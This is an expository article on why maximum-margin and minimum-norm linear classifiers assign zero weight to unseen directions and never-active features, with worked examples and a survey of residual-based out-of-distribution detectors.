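# When maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers ignore features that training never tested

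## Linear classifiers, margins and the directions covered by the data

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. Each input is a list of numbers, called features. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. Training sets the weights using examples whose class is known. Many sets of weights usually fit the examples perfectly, so a training method also needs a way to choose one. Two standard choices are the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies farthest from the nearest training point, and the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among all solutions that fit the data.

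Suppose a linear classifier fits its training data without error, and one feature was zero in every training example. The weight on that feature never affected an output during training, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the weight is right. Maximum-margin and minimum-norm classifiers set the weight to zero, which may help, hurt or make no difference when a new input has a nonzero value for that feature.

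Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) illustrate the problem in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* with a neural network that learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. In all the training photos, the top-left pixel happens to be red. The training data don't rule out a network that swaps cats and dogs whenever that pixel is yellow, though nobody seriously expects this to happen. In their simpler version, the correct label is the first feature, and the second feature is 0 throughout training. A rule that flips the label whenever the second feature is 1 fits the training data perfectly, but it is wrong on every test example if the second feature is 1 throughout testing.

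A linear classifier cannot represent that flipping rule, but it can fail in a cruder way. If it gives the second feature a large enough weight to outweigh the rest of the sum, it assigns every input with that feature switched on to the same class. Aaronson and colleagues draw from the puzzle the general lesson that success on new kinds of input depends on which rules the learning algorithm favours by default, even when the training data, the test conditions and the set of rules under consideration are fixed. Largest margin and smallest norm are two such defaults, and they are simple enough to work out exactly.

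Never-active features, meaning features that stay at zero throughout training, are common. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a classifier that decides whether a short document is about sports. It has one feature per dictionary word, equal to 1 if the word occurs in the document and 0 if not. English has more than 100,000 words, and if a word is missing from all the training documents, its feature is never active.

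Training sets often miss rare features. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) study a model in which each feature appears independently with its own probability, and some features are so rare that they appear only a few times or never. A feature with probability p is absent from all n examples with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A training set of a thousand documents therefore has about a 37% chance of missing a word that occurs in one document in a thousand, and about a 90% chance of missing a word that occurs in one in ten thousand.

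### Scores, labels and margins

Some notation first. An input x has features x₁, x₂ and so on, and the classifier has a weight for each: w₁, w₂ and so on. (A numeral below the line marks a feature; the letter i marks the i-th training example.) The score of x is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … 

The label y is +1 or −1, and the classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. The prediction is correct exactly when y(w·x) is positive. Training data are separable if some w classifies every training example correctly. Many classifiers also add a constant, called the offset, to the score, but the definitions below omit it.

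The norm of w, written ‖w‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The decision boundary is the set of inputs with a score of zero, which is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three. Without an offset, the boundary passes through the origin, and an input x lies at distance |w·x| / ‖w‖ from it. The margin of a separating w is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, which is the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖ over the training examples.

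Suppose there are two training points, (3, 4) with label + and (−3, −4) with label −. The weights (1, 0) separate them with scores of 3 and −3 and a norm of 1, so the margin is 3. The weights (3, 4) also separate them, with scores of 25 and −25 and a norm of 5, so the margin is 5. No weights give a larger margin, because both points lie 5 from the origin and the boundary passes through it. Doubling the weights to (6, 8) doubles both the scores and the norm, so the margin stays at 5.

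The margin depends on the units of the inputs. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out, a large margin is meaningful only relative to the scale of the inputs, since multiplying every input by a large number enlarges the margin without improving the classifier. Changing the units of one feature alone, say from metres to centimetres, stretches the space unevenly, so a different boundary may have the largest margin.

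### Largest margin and smallest norm

The usual way to find the maximum-margin classifier is to solve the hard-margin problem, the original form of the support vector machine, which goes back to work by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik in 1992 and by Cortes and Vapnik in 1995:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Distance does not appear anywhere in it. The problem asks for short weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. That this yields the largest margin takes two lines to show:

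1. Rescaling w changes neither its predictions nor its margin, so rescale any separating w until its smallest yᵢ(w·xᵢ) equals 1.
2. The margin of the rescaled w is 1 / ‖w‖, which is largest when ‖w‖ is smallest.

Sutherland (2025) gives the argument in this form in the lecture notes *Implicit Regularization and Margins*. In *Learning Theory from First Principles*, Bach (2025) explains that one can either fix the length of w and maximise the smallest score, or fix the smallest score and minimise the length. In the two-point example, fixing the smallest score at 1 shrinks the weights (1, 0) to (1/3, 0), with length 1/3 and margin 3. The weights (3, 4) shrink to (0.12, 0.16), with length 0.2 and margin 5.

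Support vectors are the training examples that help determine the maximum-margin classifier. They lie at the minimum distance, 1 / ‖w‖, from the boundary. Removing an example farther from the boundary would not change the classifier.

Regression has a close relative of this problem. There the aim is to match a numerical target for each example instead of merely getting its sign right. Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the targets in a vector y. Fitting the data exactly means Xw = y, and with more features than examples this typically has infinitely many solutions. The minimum-norm solution is the answer to

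minimise ½‖w‖² subject to Xw = y.

Minimum-norm regression therefore has the same objective as the hard-margin problem, but with equalities instead of inequalities. In the two-point example, with the labels +1 and −1 as targets, both rows of X give the same condition, 3w₁ + 4w₂ = 1. The weights (1/3, 0), (0, 1/4) and (−1, 1) all satisfy it, but the shortest solution is (0.12, 0.16), which is also the maximum-margin classifier. The two problems have the same solution here because both training points are support vectors. In general their solutions can differ, because the hard-margin problem allows an easy example to score 5 or 50, while the regression problem requires every score to equal its target.

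Which solution is smallest depends on the norm. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the example of a single condition, w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. The solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (1/5, 2/5), which uses both features. Among solutions without negative weights, the one with the smallest sum of weights is (0, 1/2), which drops the first feature even though it was active in the data. "Minimum-norm" means minimum Euclidean norm unless another norm is named.

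Both problems might look like arbitrary things to ask for. The reason to care about them is gradient descent, the standard training procedure. It starts from some initial weights, measures how the training error would change if each weight moved slightly, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For squared error on n examples one step, in the form Bach uses, is

w ← w − (γ/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y),

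where γ is the step size and Xw − y lists the current errors. The product with Xᵀ adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its own error. Every step therefore moves the weights by some combination of training inputs. Started from zero with suitably small steps, the procedure arrives at the minimum-norm solution of Xw = y. On separable data with the logistic loss, a standard error measure for classification that keeps falling as correct scores grow, the weights increase without limit and it is their direction that settles down, on the maximum-margin classifier.

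The training procedure favours small weights or wide margins even when the objective does not include that preference. This is usually called implicit regularisation. Zhao cautions that the term does not imply good performance on new inputs. It means only that the algorithm behaves as if it preferred some solutions, and whether the preference helps depends on the data and the model.

### What the training inputs cover

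If someone knows that temperature changes at a steady rate in any given direction, they can find the rate along a table's length and across its width by measuring the temperature at many points on the table top. These measurements give no information about the upward rate, and taking more of them on the same table top would not help.

The surface of the table corresponds to the training span: all the directions one can build by scaling the training inputs and adding them together. The vertical corresponds to an unseen direction, one at right angles to the whole training span. In symbols, u is an unseen direction if u·xᵢ = 0 for every training input. Adding any multiple of u to the weights then leaves every training score as it was:

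(w + cu)·xᵢ = w·xᵢ + c(u·xᵢ) = w·xᵢ.

The weight vectors w and w + cu fit the training data equally well, but they can give opposite answers on a new input that has a component along u.

Height in this picture has to be measured from the table top, so that each reading has height zero. If it were measured from the floor, every reading would have the same height of perhaps 70 centimetres, and height would contribute to every score. A feature that is constant at any value is uninformative in the everyday sense, but only one that is constant at zero is a never-active feature and is guaranteed to give an unseen direction. Whether the red pixel is such a feature depends on whether the programmer coded red as 0 or as 1.

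The simplest unseen direction u corresponds to a feature that is zero in every training example, with a 1 in that feature's place and zeros elsewhere. Unseen directions can also combine features that were active in training. With the training points (3, 4) and (−3, −4), both features are non-zero in both examples, but (4, −3) is an unseen direction because 4·3 − 3·4 = 0. Unseen directions are common because n examples span at most n dimensions. A document classifier with 100,000 word features and 1,000 training documents therefore has at least 99,000 dimensions of unseen directions, even if every word occurs somewhere in the training set.

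The correct rule may point partly outside the training span. Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, build a regression problem where this happens. Each training input combines one informative feature, always at the same value, with nuisance features that have no bearing on the label. A miniature version has a single training input (2, 1) with target 1, and the correct rule uses only the first feature, so its weights are (1/2, 0). These weights fit the example exactly, but they lie outside the training span, which contains only multiples of (2, 1). Ranade and Sahai call linear rules built from the training inputs "span predictors", and these are the only rules that gradient descent from zero can produce in a linear model. In their problem, gradient descent from zero therefore cannot reach the best rule, even though the informative feature is present in every training example.

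### The running example

A much smaller data set is enough to follow most of what happens in unseen directions. It has two features and two training points:

| Training input | Label |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + |
| (−1, 0) | − |

The labels come from a rule with weights (1, 2), which the learner does not know. The rule gives the first point a score of 1 and the second a score of −1, so the labels are correct, and the scores also equal the targets +1 and −1 if we treat the task as regression. The second feature is zero at both training points, so the training span is the horizontal axis and (0, 1) is the unseen direction.

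It is impossible to tell from the training examples that the second weight is 2. Weights of (1, 2), (1, 0) and (1, −50) all give the same two scores, and adding more examples with the second feature at zero would not distinguish them. The weight a trained classifier gives the second feature must therefore come from something other than these examples, such as the initial weights or the rule that selects among solutions that fit the data.

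## Finding the directions that carry no training signal

The unseen direction is easy to spot with two features and two training points, but a matrix with thousands of rows and columns needs a two-step calculation. The first step is to list the never-active features, whose columns contain only zeros. The second is to take the singular value decomposition of the data matrix, which also finds unseen directions that combine several features.

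The decomposition produces perpendicular directions of length 1, each with a number called its singular value. A classifier whose weights are a direction v gives each training example a score, and the singular value of v is the square root of the sum of the squares of these scores. The first direction has the largest possible singular value, and each later one has the largest possible among directions perpendicular to those before it. If the singular value is zero, every training example gets a score of zero, so v is an unseen direction.

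### A matrix worked by hand

Take three examples with four features: A = (1, 1, 1, 0), B = (−1, −1, 1, 0) and C = (0, 0, 1, 0). The first two features are always equal, the third is always 1 and the fourth is never active. The decomposition gives four directions (dividing by √2 brings the length to 1):

| Direction | Scores of A, B, C | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 | √2, −√2, 0 | 2 |
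| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 1, 1 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The last two directions are unseen.

Software can obscure this result in two ways. When several singular values are zero, a program may return any perpendicular set of directions within the unseen space, such as two mixtures of (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Listing the never-active features first helps with this. Many programs also offer a compact decomposition, which returns only three directions for three examples and therefore omits one of the two unseen directions.

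P examples with N features leave at least N − P unseen directions. Here the minimum is one, but there are two, because C is the average of A and B and so adds no new direction. In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani and Saxe (2017) calculate the typical singular values for random Gaussian inputs. With half as many examples as features, half of the squared singular values are exactly zero, and the rest lie between about 0.09 and 2.9 in their units. They call the zero directions a "frozen subspace" because gradient descent never moves the weights along them. With as many examples as features, the gap between zero and the other values closes, and many squared singular values are tiny but not zero.

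### Cases that are easy to confuse

A feature can end up with a zero or unreliable weight for several reasons, and only some of them involve an unseen direction.

| Case | Unseen direction? |
|---|---|
| Never active | Yes, the feature itself |
| Constant but not zero | Only if the classifier also has an offset |
| Two features always equal | Yes, their difference |
| Balanced across the labels | No |
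| Present but not needed for the margin | No |
| Present and misleading | No |
| Present, but another feature already explains the labels | No |

(The "no" entries assume that the feature isn't also tied to others, as in the third row.)

**Constant features.** Without an offset, the training data constrain the weight of a constant feature, as with height measured from the floor. An offset also adds a fixed amount to every score, so when there is one, the data constrain only the sum of the two amounts. If the feature is always 1 in training, a weight of 2 with an offset of −2 gives the same training scores as setting both to zero, but the scores differ by 2 on a new input where the feature is 0. Many programs subtract each feature's average before the decomposition, which turns a constant feature into a column of zeros. This step is correct only if the classifier has an offset.

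If two thermometers always agree, training constrains only the sum of their weights. Weights of (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (10, −9) fit the training data equally well, but their predictions differ if one thermometer fails. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) study Bayesian neural networks, which keep a probability distribution over weights. They prove that if a feature is zero in every training example, training doesn't change the distribution of its first-layer weights, provided those weights were independent of the others beforehand. They trace the networks' poor performance on changed inputs to linear dependencies among features. Dead pixels, which are black in every training image, are a special case.

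**Balanced features.** The data still test the weight of a feature that appears equally often with both labels, and the right weight need not be zero. Suppose (2, 1) and (0, −1) have label + while (0, 1) and (−2, −1) have label −. In each class, the second feature is 1 for one point and −1 for the other. Weights of (1, −1) give scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1, because subtracting the second feature cancels a disturbance in the first. The first feature alone gives two of the points a score of zero.

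A maximum-margin classifier can give zero weight to a feature that is active in training if the feature isn't needed for the margin. Adding (5, 1) with label + to the running example makes the second feature active, but the maximum-margin weights remain (1, 0) because the new point is already far from the boundary.

Training data can also affect a weight in the wrong way. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analyses linear classifiers that come to rely on features, such as an image's background, that correlate with the label only during training. The decomposition can't identify these misleading features, because they may have large singular values.

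With the logistic loss, an example contributes less to each update as its score for the correct label grows. If one feature quickly gives every example a high score, little gradient remains to train a second feature that predicts the label just as well. Researchers call this gradient starvation. The second feature carries training signal, but the signal fades before the feature's weight has grown much.

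An output class that never occurs is a different matter again. Suppose a classifier has separate weights for cats, dogs and horses, and the training data contain no horses. The softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. Training then raises the probability of the correct class, which lowers the others. For each example x, the horse weights change by

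−γ p x,

where p is the probability the classifier currently gives to "horse" and γ is the step size. This is never zero for a non-zero input, although it shrinks as p falls. If all weights start at zero, p is 1/3, and the changes for A, B and C add up to −γ(0, 0, 1, 0). Training therefore makes "horse" less likely on inputs like these even though it has never seen a horse. The horse weight on the fourth feature stays put, because that feature is zero in every example.

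### Measuring exposure in a new input

How much an unseen direction matters in use depends on the inputs that arrive. Split a new input x into a part inside the training span and a part x⊥ at right angles to it. Its exposure is the share of its squared length that lies outside:

exposure = ‖x⊥‖² / ‖x‖².

For the matrix above, take the new input (3, 1, 1, 1), with squared length 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The first two features differ by 2, which contributes 2²/2 = 2 to the squared length of the outside part, and the never-active feature contributes 1. The exposure is 3/12, or 25%. An extra weight component in the unseen directions could change this input's score by up to √3 times the component's length.

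An input can have zero exposure and still be very different from the training data. For example, (100, 100, 1, 0) has zero exposure because it lies entirely inside the training span, but two of its features are a hundred times larger than anything in training.

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an input lies even partly outside the span of everything the training distribution can produce, it cannot be a typical product of that distribution. In practice, however, one has only a sample, and ordinary new inputs can lie partly outside the sample's span. With P random Gaussian training inputs and N features, an ordinary new input has an average exposure of 1 − P/N, so with half as many examples as features, about half of its squared length lies outside the span. One should therefore compare an input's exposure with that of ordinary inputs held out from training. If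 the training inputs span the whole space, every exposure is zero and the measure detects nothing, as *GradPCA* also points out.

### Detectors built on the idea

Several methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs use this split, mostly with image classifiers. They usually apply it to the features that a neural network computes just before its last layer, which is a linear classifier. The standard measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random ordinary one, which is 50% for guessing.

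*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) describes an early detector, NuSA, which measures how much of a layer's input lies in the null space of the layer's weights, the directions that have no effect on its output. Because NuSA finds these directions from the weights instead of the training data, they may not be the ones missing from training. In the matrix above, weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) ignore the third feature even though it appeared in every example, while weights of (1/2, 1/2, 0, 7) respond to the fourth, which appeared in none.

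Cook and colleagues trained small networks on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, and treated the other five as outliers. Averaged over all 252 choices of five classes, NuSA performed better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three that compare an input directly with training examples. In *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) also take the split from the classifier's weights, so their detector needs no training data.

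Virtual-logit matching, or ViM, uses the training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, proceed as follows:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space so that the last layer needs no offset.
2. Keep the directions with the largest singular values and measure the length of what remains of the new input, called the residual.
3. Rescale the residual so that its average on training images matches the average top class score.
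4. Treat it as the score of an extra class, "none of the above", and use that class's softmax probability as the warning signal.

For a network trained on ImageNet-1K, a photo collection with a thousand classes, the residual alone reached an AUROC of 97.7% on images of textures but only 76.8% on iNaturalist, a set of photos of living species. Adding the class scores raised these figures to 98.9% and 89.3%. The iNaturalist photos had the smallest average residual of the four test sets, so they differed from the training images mainly in ways the residual doesn't capture.

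PRISM, introduced in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), addresses this weakness. It combines features from several layers, then multiplies the squared residual by a measure of how far the input lies from the known classes within the main directions. Across natural, medical and industrial images, PRISM averaged 93.9%, against 86.9% for ViM and 82.0% for the earlier residual score alone. Which part of PRISM works better depends on the images. On medical images, the residual part alone scored 95.7% and the distance part 91.4%, but on ImageNet they scored 76.4% and 89.9%.

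*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) uses the direction of a residual instead of its length. The residual is the part of the input at right angles to the weights of the predicted class, and the method checks whether it points in the usual direction for that class. Combined with a confidence score, this check averaged 84.9% over five pairings of network and data set, compared with 81.6% for ViM.

GradPCA is the closest of these detectors to the exposure measure. It takes the gradient, which lists how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each weight, and measures how much of it lies inside the main training directions. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the input. On CIFAR-100, a similar photo collection with a hundred classes, GradPCA averaged 94.0% with a network first trained on a larger image collection, the best result among the methods Seleznova and colleagues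 compared. With a network trained only on CIFAR-100, it averaged 86.0%, while another method averaged 88.6%.

Detectors that use only the class scores can't distinguish two inputs that differ only along the null space of the last layer. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues, 2025) shows that such inputs get identical scores, however far apart they are. The loss of information can also hurt classification. In *Don't forget the nullspace!*, Idnani, Madan and colleagues (2023) found networks that failed on new kinds of images because the images fell in the null space of the features learnt in training.

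### Choosing a cut-off for "near zero"

Real measurements rarely produce a singular value of exactly zero. If the first two features of A were measured as 1.01 and 0.99 instead of 1 and 1, the smallest of the three singular values would rise from zero to about 0.006. NumPy, a common numerical library, would then count the direction as tested by default, because its cut-off allows only for rounding error and is near 10⁻¹⁵ for this matrix.

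A small error in one target can then change the weights a lot. Suppose the correct regression targets for A, B and C are 1, −1 and 0, but someone records C's as 0.1. Weights of 1/2 on each of the first two features would fit the correct targets, but an exact fit to the recorded ones needs −9.45 and 10.55. With a cut-off of 0.01, the direction would count as unseen and both weights would stay close to 1/2.

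In Advani and Saxe's model, fitting a direction helps only if its squared singular value, λ, exceeds the noise variance divided by the typical squared size of the true weight. This is because training to completion leaves an average squared error of (noise variance)/λ in the weight along that direction, while leaving the weight at zero gives an error equal to the true weight's typical squared size. People seldom know the noise variance or the typical size of the true weight, so they use rules of thumb. GradPCA keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the total squared length of the (centred) data it decomposes. ViM keeps 1,000 directions if there are more than 1,500 features, and 512 otherwise. PRISM's average result changed by less than half a point when Krumpl and colleagues varied the number of directions from 128 to 768, although on medical images it fell from 95.2% at 256 directions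 to 93.5% at 768.

A percentage rule can discard rare features that training did test. In a thousand documents with a hundred distinct words each, the squared entries add up to 100,000, and a word that occurs in one document contributes 1, so a 99% rule can drop hundreds of such words. Changing units can also push a useful direction below the cut-off, since recording a distance in kilometres instead of metres divides its column by a thousand, but an exact zero stays zero in any units.

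A direction with a small singular value can still matter for the label. A fault in a heating system, for example, may show up only as a slight difference between two temperatures that otherwise rise and fall together. Conversely, inputs can vary a lot in a direction that the classifier ignores. In *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) examined a direction in an ImageNet network that raises all class scores equally and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. It aligned most strongly with the direction of greatest variance in the training features. They therefore decompose the classifier's weights instead, and place the cut-off so that the decisive and insignificant parts of the training features have about the same average length. For inputs very unlike the training data, comparing the insignificant parts gave an AUROC of 92.7%, against 71.6%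 when they chose the directions by variance.

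## Why the largest margin and the smallest norm give zero weight

Weight along an unseen direction makes the weight vector longer without changing the training scores. The maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions are the shortest vectors that meet their respective conditions, so they have no weight along unseen directions.

### Splitting the weights in two

Let w be any weight vector that meets the conditions of either problem. The maximum-margin problem requires each training example to score at least 1 on the correct side, and the minimum-norm problem requires each score to equal its target.

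1. Write w = p + u, where p lies in the training span and u is at right angles to it. Every vector splits like this in exactly one way.
2. Since u·xᵢ = 0 for every training input, w·xᵢ = p·xᵢ. The vector p therefore gives the same training scores as w and meets the same conditions.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖w‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖u‖². Unless u is zero, p is shorter than w.
4. The shortest vector that meets the conditions therefore has u = 0.

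In the running example, the rule behind the labels has weights (1, 2). These split into p = (1, 0) and u = (0, 2), and dropping u reduces the squared length from 5 to 1. An exact fit requires w₁ = 1, and the hard-margin conditions require w₁ ≥ 1, so (1, 0) is the shortest solution to both problems. The classifier gives the second feature a weight of zero although its true weight is 2.

Maximizing the margin also gives c = 0. Weights of (1, c) give the two training points scores of 1 and −1 whatever c is, so the margin is 1/√(1 + c²). It is 1 when c = 0 and about 0.45 when c = 2. With c = 0 the boundary is a vertical line halfway between the points, and any other value tilts the line closer to both of them.

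If a classifier's weights have no component along an unseen direction, a feature is guaranteed zero weight only when that direction involves the feature alone, as it does for a feature that is never active in training. For example, the weights (1/3, 0) fit the training points (3, 4) and (−3, −4) and ignore the second feature. These weights are the sum of (0.12, 0.16), which lies in the span of the training points, and about (0.21, −0.16), which is orthogonal to it. Removing the orthogonal part changes the second feature's weight from 0 to 0.16.

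### The representer theorem

The proof uses only two facts about the problem: the conditions depend on the weights through the training scores alone, and shorter weights are better. Any problem of this kind has a solution built from the training inputs,

w = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ,

where the c's are ordinary numbers. (Here x₁ to xₙ are whole training inputs, not features.) This is the representer theorem. Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola (2001), in *A Generalized Representer Theorem*, prove it for any cost that depends on the training scores, plus any strictly increasing function of the norm. The cost can be infinite when a score breaks a condition, so the theorem covers the hard-margin problem and exact regression. It also covers milder versions that accept some training error in return for shorter weights.

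Schölkopf and colleagues credit the original theorem to a 1971 paper by the statisticians George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba. It covered a squared-norm penalty combined with either squared error or exact conditions. Kimeldorf and Wahba were studying smoothing splines, which are curves fitted to noisy points with a penalty on bending. In *Statistical Model Building, Machine Learning, and the Ah-Ha Moment* (2013), Wahba recalls that the proof was "a very simple geometric argument". She is fairly sure it was Kimeldorf who thought the result too trivial to submit, but a journal accepted it within three weeks. At a conference in 1996, Wahba spoke about such problems just before Vladimir Vapnik presented the support vector machine, and during his talk someone in the audience called out, "That looks like Grace Wahba's stuff."

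The theorem doesn't force a weight to zero if the penalty leaves it out. For example, a smoothing spline penalises only bending, so any straight line can be added to it without changing the penalty. Likewise, if the penalty in the running example covered only w₁, then w₂ could take any value. Schölkopf and colleagues have a version of the theorem that allows unpenalised parts, but it requires those parts to be distinguishable from one another on the training inputs. A never-active feature doesn't meet this requirement because its column contains only zeros.

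The penalty must also keep rising with the norm for every best solution to lie in the training span. Suppose the penalty is zero until the norm exceeds 10. Then (1, 5) is as good an answer to the running example as (1, 0). The theorem still guarantees that at least one best solution lies in the span, but a program might return one outside it.

Finally, the penalty must measure length from zero. If it measures distance from some other vector w₀, the solution keeps w₀'s component in the unseen directions. With w₀ = (0, 3), the solution in the running example becomes (1, 3).

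### Only the hardest examples count towards the margin

The maximum-margin weights have a more specific form, known as the dual form:

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0,

where αᵢ is zero for every example that scores more than 1 on the correct side. Boser et al. (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, already express their solution as a combination of "supporting patterns", their name for support vectors.

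Sutherland gives a short proof that weights of this form are the shortest possible. Let w have this form and meet the hard-margin conditions, and let v be any other vector that meets them. Then

w·v = Σ αᵢ yᵢ(v·xᵢ) ≥ Σ αᵢ,

because each yᵢ(v·xᵢ) is at least 1. For w itself,

w·w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢ,

because yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is exactly 1 wherever αᵢ isn't zero. Together these give w·v ≥ ‖w‖². Since w·v is never more than ‖w‖ times ‖v‖, v must be at least as long as w. Sutherland also proves the converse, that the maximum-margin solution always has the dual form.

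In the running example, α = 1/2 for both points works: half of (1, 0) minus half of (−1, 0) is (1, 0).

The dual form also gives the weight on any single feature j:

wⱼ = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ,

where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in example i. If the feature is never active, every term is zero. But the sum is also zero if the feature is active only in examples with αᵢ = 0, however many of those there are.

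Suppose we add a thousand examples at (5, 1) with label + and a thousand at (−5, −1) with label − to the running example. The sign of the second feature now matches the label in 2,000 of the 2,002 examples, and the feature is inactive in the other two. The weights (1, 0) give the new examples scores of 5 and −5, so they meet all the conditions. They are also still a combination of the original two points, so by Sutherland's argument they are still the shortest weights that meet the conditions. The second feature therefore gets a weight of zero, however many such examples we add.

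A single harder example would change the weights. Suppose we add one example at (1/2, 1) with label + instead of the two thousand easy examples. The weights (1, 0) give it a score of only 1/2, so they no longer meet the conditions. The new solution is (1, 1/2), which is 3/4 of (1, 0) plus 1/2 of (1/2, 1). The size of a maximum-margin weight therefore depends on whether the feature helped with the examples nearest the boundary, and it is a poor guide to how often the feature appeared or how well it predicted the label.

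In minimum-norm regression, even easy examples can change the solution, because every score must equal its target. Suppose we add (5, 1) to the running example. The true rule gives it a score of 7, and if we use 7 as the target, the solution is (1, 2), which matches the true rule. If we use the label +1 as the target, the solution is (1, −4), because the second feature has to bring the score down from 5 to 1. The coefficients on the training inputs can also be negative here: (1, 2) is 2 times (5, 1) minus 9 times (1, 0).

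The logistic loss with a penalty on the length of the weight vector falls between the two. Wahba notes that its solution lies in the same span as the support vector machine's, so a never-active feature still gets exactly zero weight. But the logistic loss never reaches zero, so every example has some influence. If we add (5, 1) with label + to the running example and minimise the total logistic loss plus 0.05‖w‖², the weights are about (2.13, 0.0002), whereas the maximum-margin classifier gives the second feature zero weight.

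### Features balanced across the labels

A feature can be active in every example, including the support vectors, and still get zero weight by symmetry. Suppose every training example has a mirror image with the same label and the same values, except that feature j has the opposite sign. Reversing the sign of wⱼ in the maximum-margin solution produces a vector of the same length. This vector gives each example the score that the original gave its mirror image, so it also meets the margin conditions. Because the maximum-margin solution has a unique weight vector, the two vectors must be equal, so wⱼ is zero.

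There can't be two different shortest vectors, because their average would also meet the conditions and be shorter than either. The two vectors are therefore the same, so wⱼ = −wⱼ and wⱼ = 0. The argument also works for minimum-norm regression if mirror images have the same target.

For example, let (1, 3) and (1, −3) have label +, and (−1, 3) and (−1, −3) have label −. The solution is (1, 0), even though the second feature has a singular value of 6 and the first only 2. The training data do test the second weight here. A second weight of c lowers the scores of two of the four examples on the correct side by 3|c|, so the first weight must rise to 1 + 3|c| to compensate. In the running example, by contrast, the only drawback of a non-zero second weight is that it increases the norm.

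This argument requires the training points to have mirror images, not just equal numbers in each class. In the earlier example of a balanced feature, (2, 1) has no mirror image at (2, −1), and the solution, (1, −1), gives the balanced feature a nonzero weight.

When a feature is coded as 0 or 1, a copy of the example with that value switched serves as the mirror image. Setting the feature's weight to zero gives both examples the score that the one with 0 already had, so the conditions still hold and the weight vector is shorter.

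### Other ways to measure the size of the weights

The splitting proof relies on Pythagoras' theorem, which is specific to Euclidean length. *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (Dinuzzo and Schölkopf, 2012) shows that, under mild technical conditions, a penalty guarantees a solution in the training span for all data sets only if it is a non-decreasing function of the Euclidean norm. This holds for common regression losses and for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use when they tolerate some training errors. The key property is that adding a part at right angles never makes the penalty smaller.

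The sum of absolute weights lacks this property. For a single training input (2, 1) with target 1, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm is (0.4, 0.2), whose absolute weights sum to 0.6. Adding (0.1, −0.2), which is at right angles to the training input, gives (0.5, 0) and lowers the sum to 0.5.

The table compares three norms on small regression problems. In the middle one, two features are always equal, like two thermometers that always agree.

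| Norm to minimise | Running example | Input (1, 1), target 1 | Input (2, 1), target 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| Sum of absolute weights | (1, 0) | (t, 1 − t) for any t from 0 to 1 | (1/2, 0) |
| Largest absolute weight | (1, w₂) for any w₂ from −1 to 1 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 1/3) |

Minimising the sum of absolute weights still gives never-active features zero weight, since any other weight would add to the sum without changing a training score. The difference appears in unseen directions that combine several features. In a small version of Ranade and Sahai's problem, the training input is (2, 1) with target 1, and the correct rule, (1/2, 0), lies outside the training span. Minimising the sum finds this rule exactly, but only because the informative feature has the larger value. If the input were (1, 2) and the first feature were still the informative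 one, the solution would be (0, 1/2), which ignores that feature.

**Largest absolute weight.** Minimizing the largest absolute weight doesn't guarantee a weight of zero, even for the never-active feature in the running example. The first weight has to be 1, so the largest absolute weight is 1 as long as w₂ is between −1 and 1. All values of w₂ in that range are equally good, including 0, 1 and −0.7, but the true value of 2 is outside it.

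Between these two extremes are norms based on the sum of |wⱼ|ᵖ, with p greater than 1. *When is there a Representer Theorem?* (2018) covers these and other well-behaved norms. The weight vector generally no longer lies in the training span, but a transformed version of it, called its dual element, does. For p = 1.5, the transformation replaces each weight by its square root (keeping the sign), up to an overall scale. For input (2, 1) with target 1, the solution is (4/9, 1/9), whose square roots, 2/3 and 1/3, are in the same ratio as the input. Never-active features have zero entries in the dual element, and a square root is zero only if the number is zero, so these features still get zero weight.

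Penalties that link features, such as one on the difference between w₁ and w₂, can give a non-zero weight even to a feature that is never active in training. The nuclear norm can also give non-zero values to entries of a weight matrix that no training example tested.

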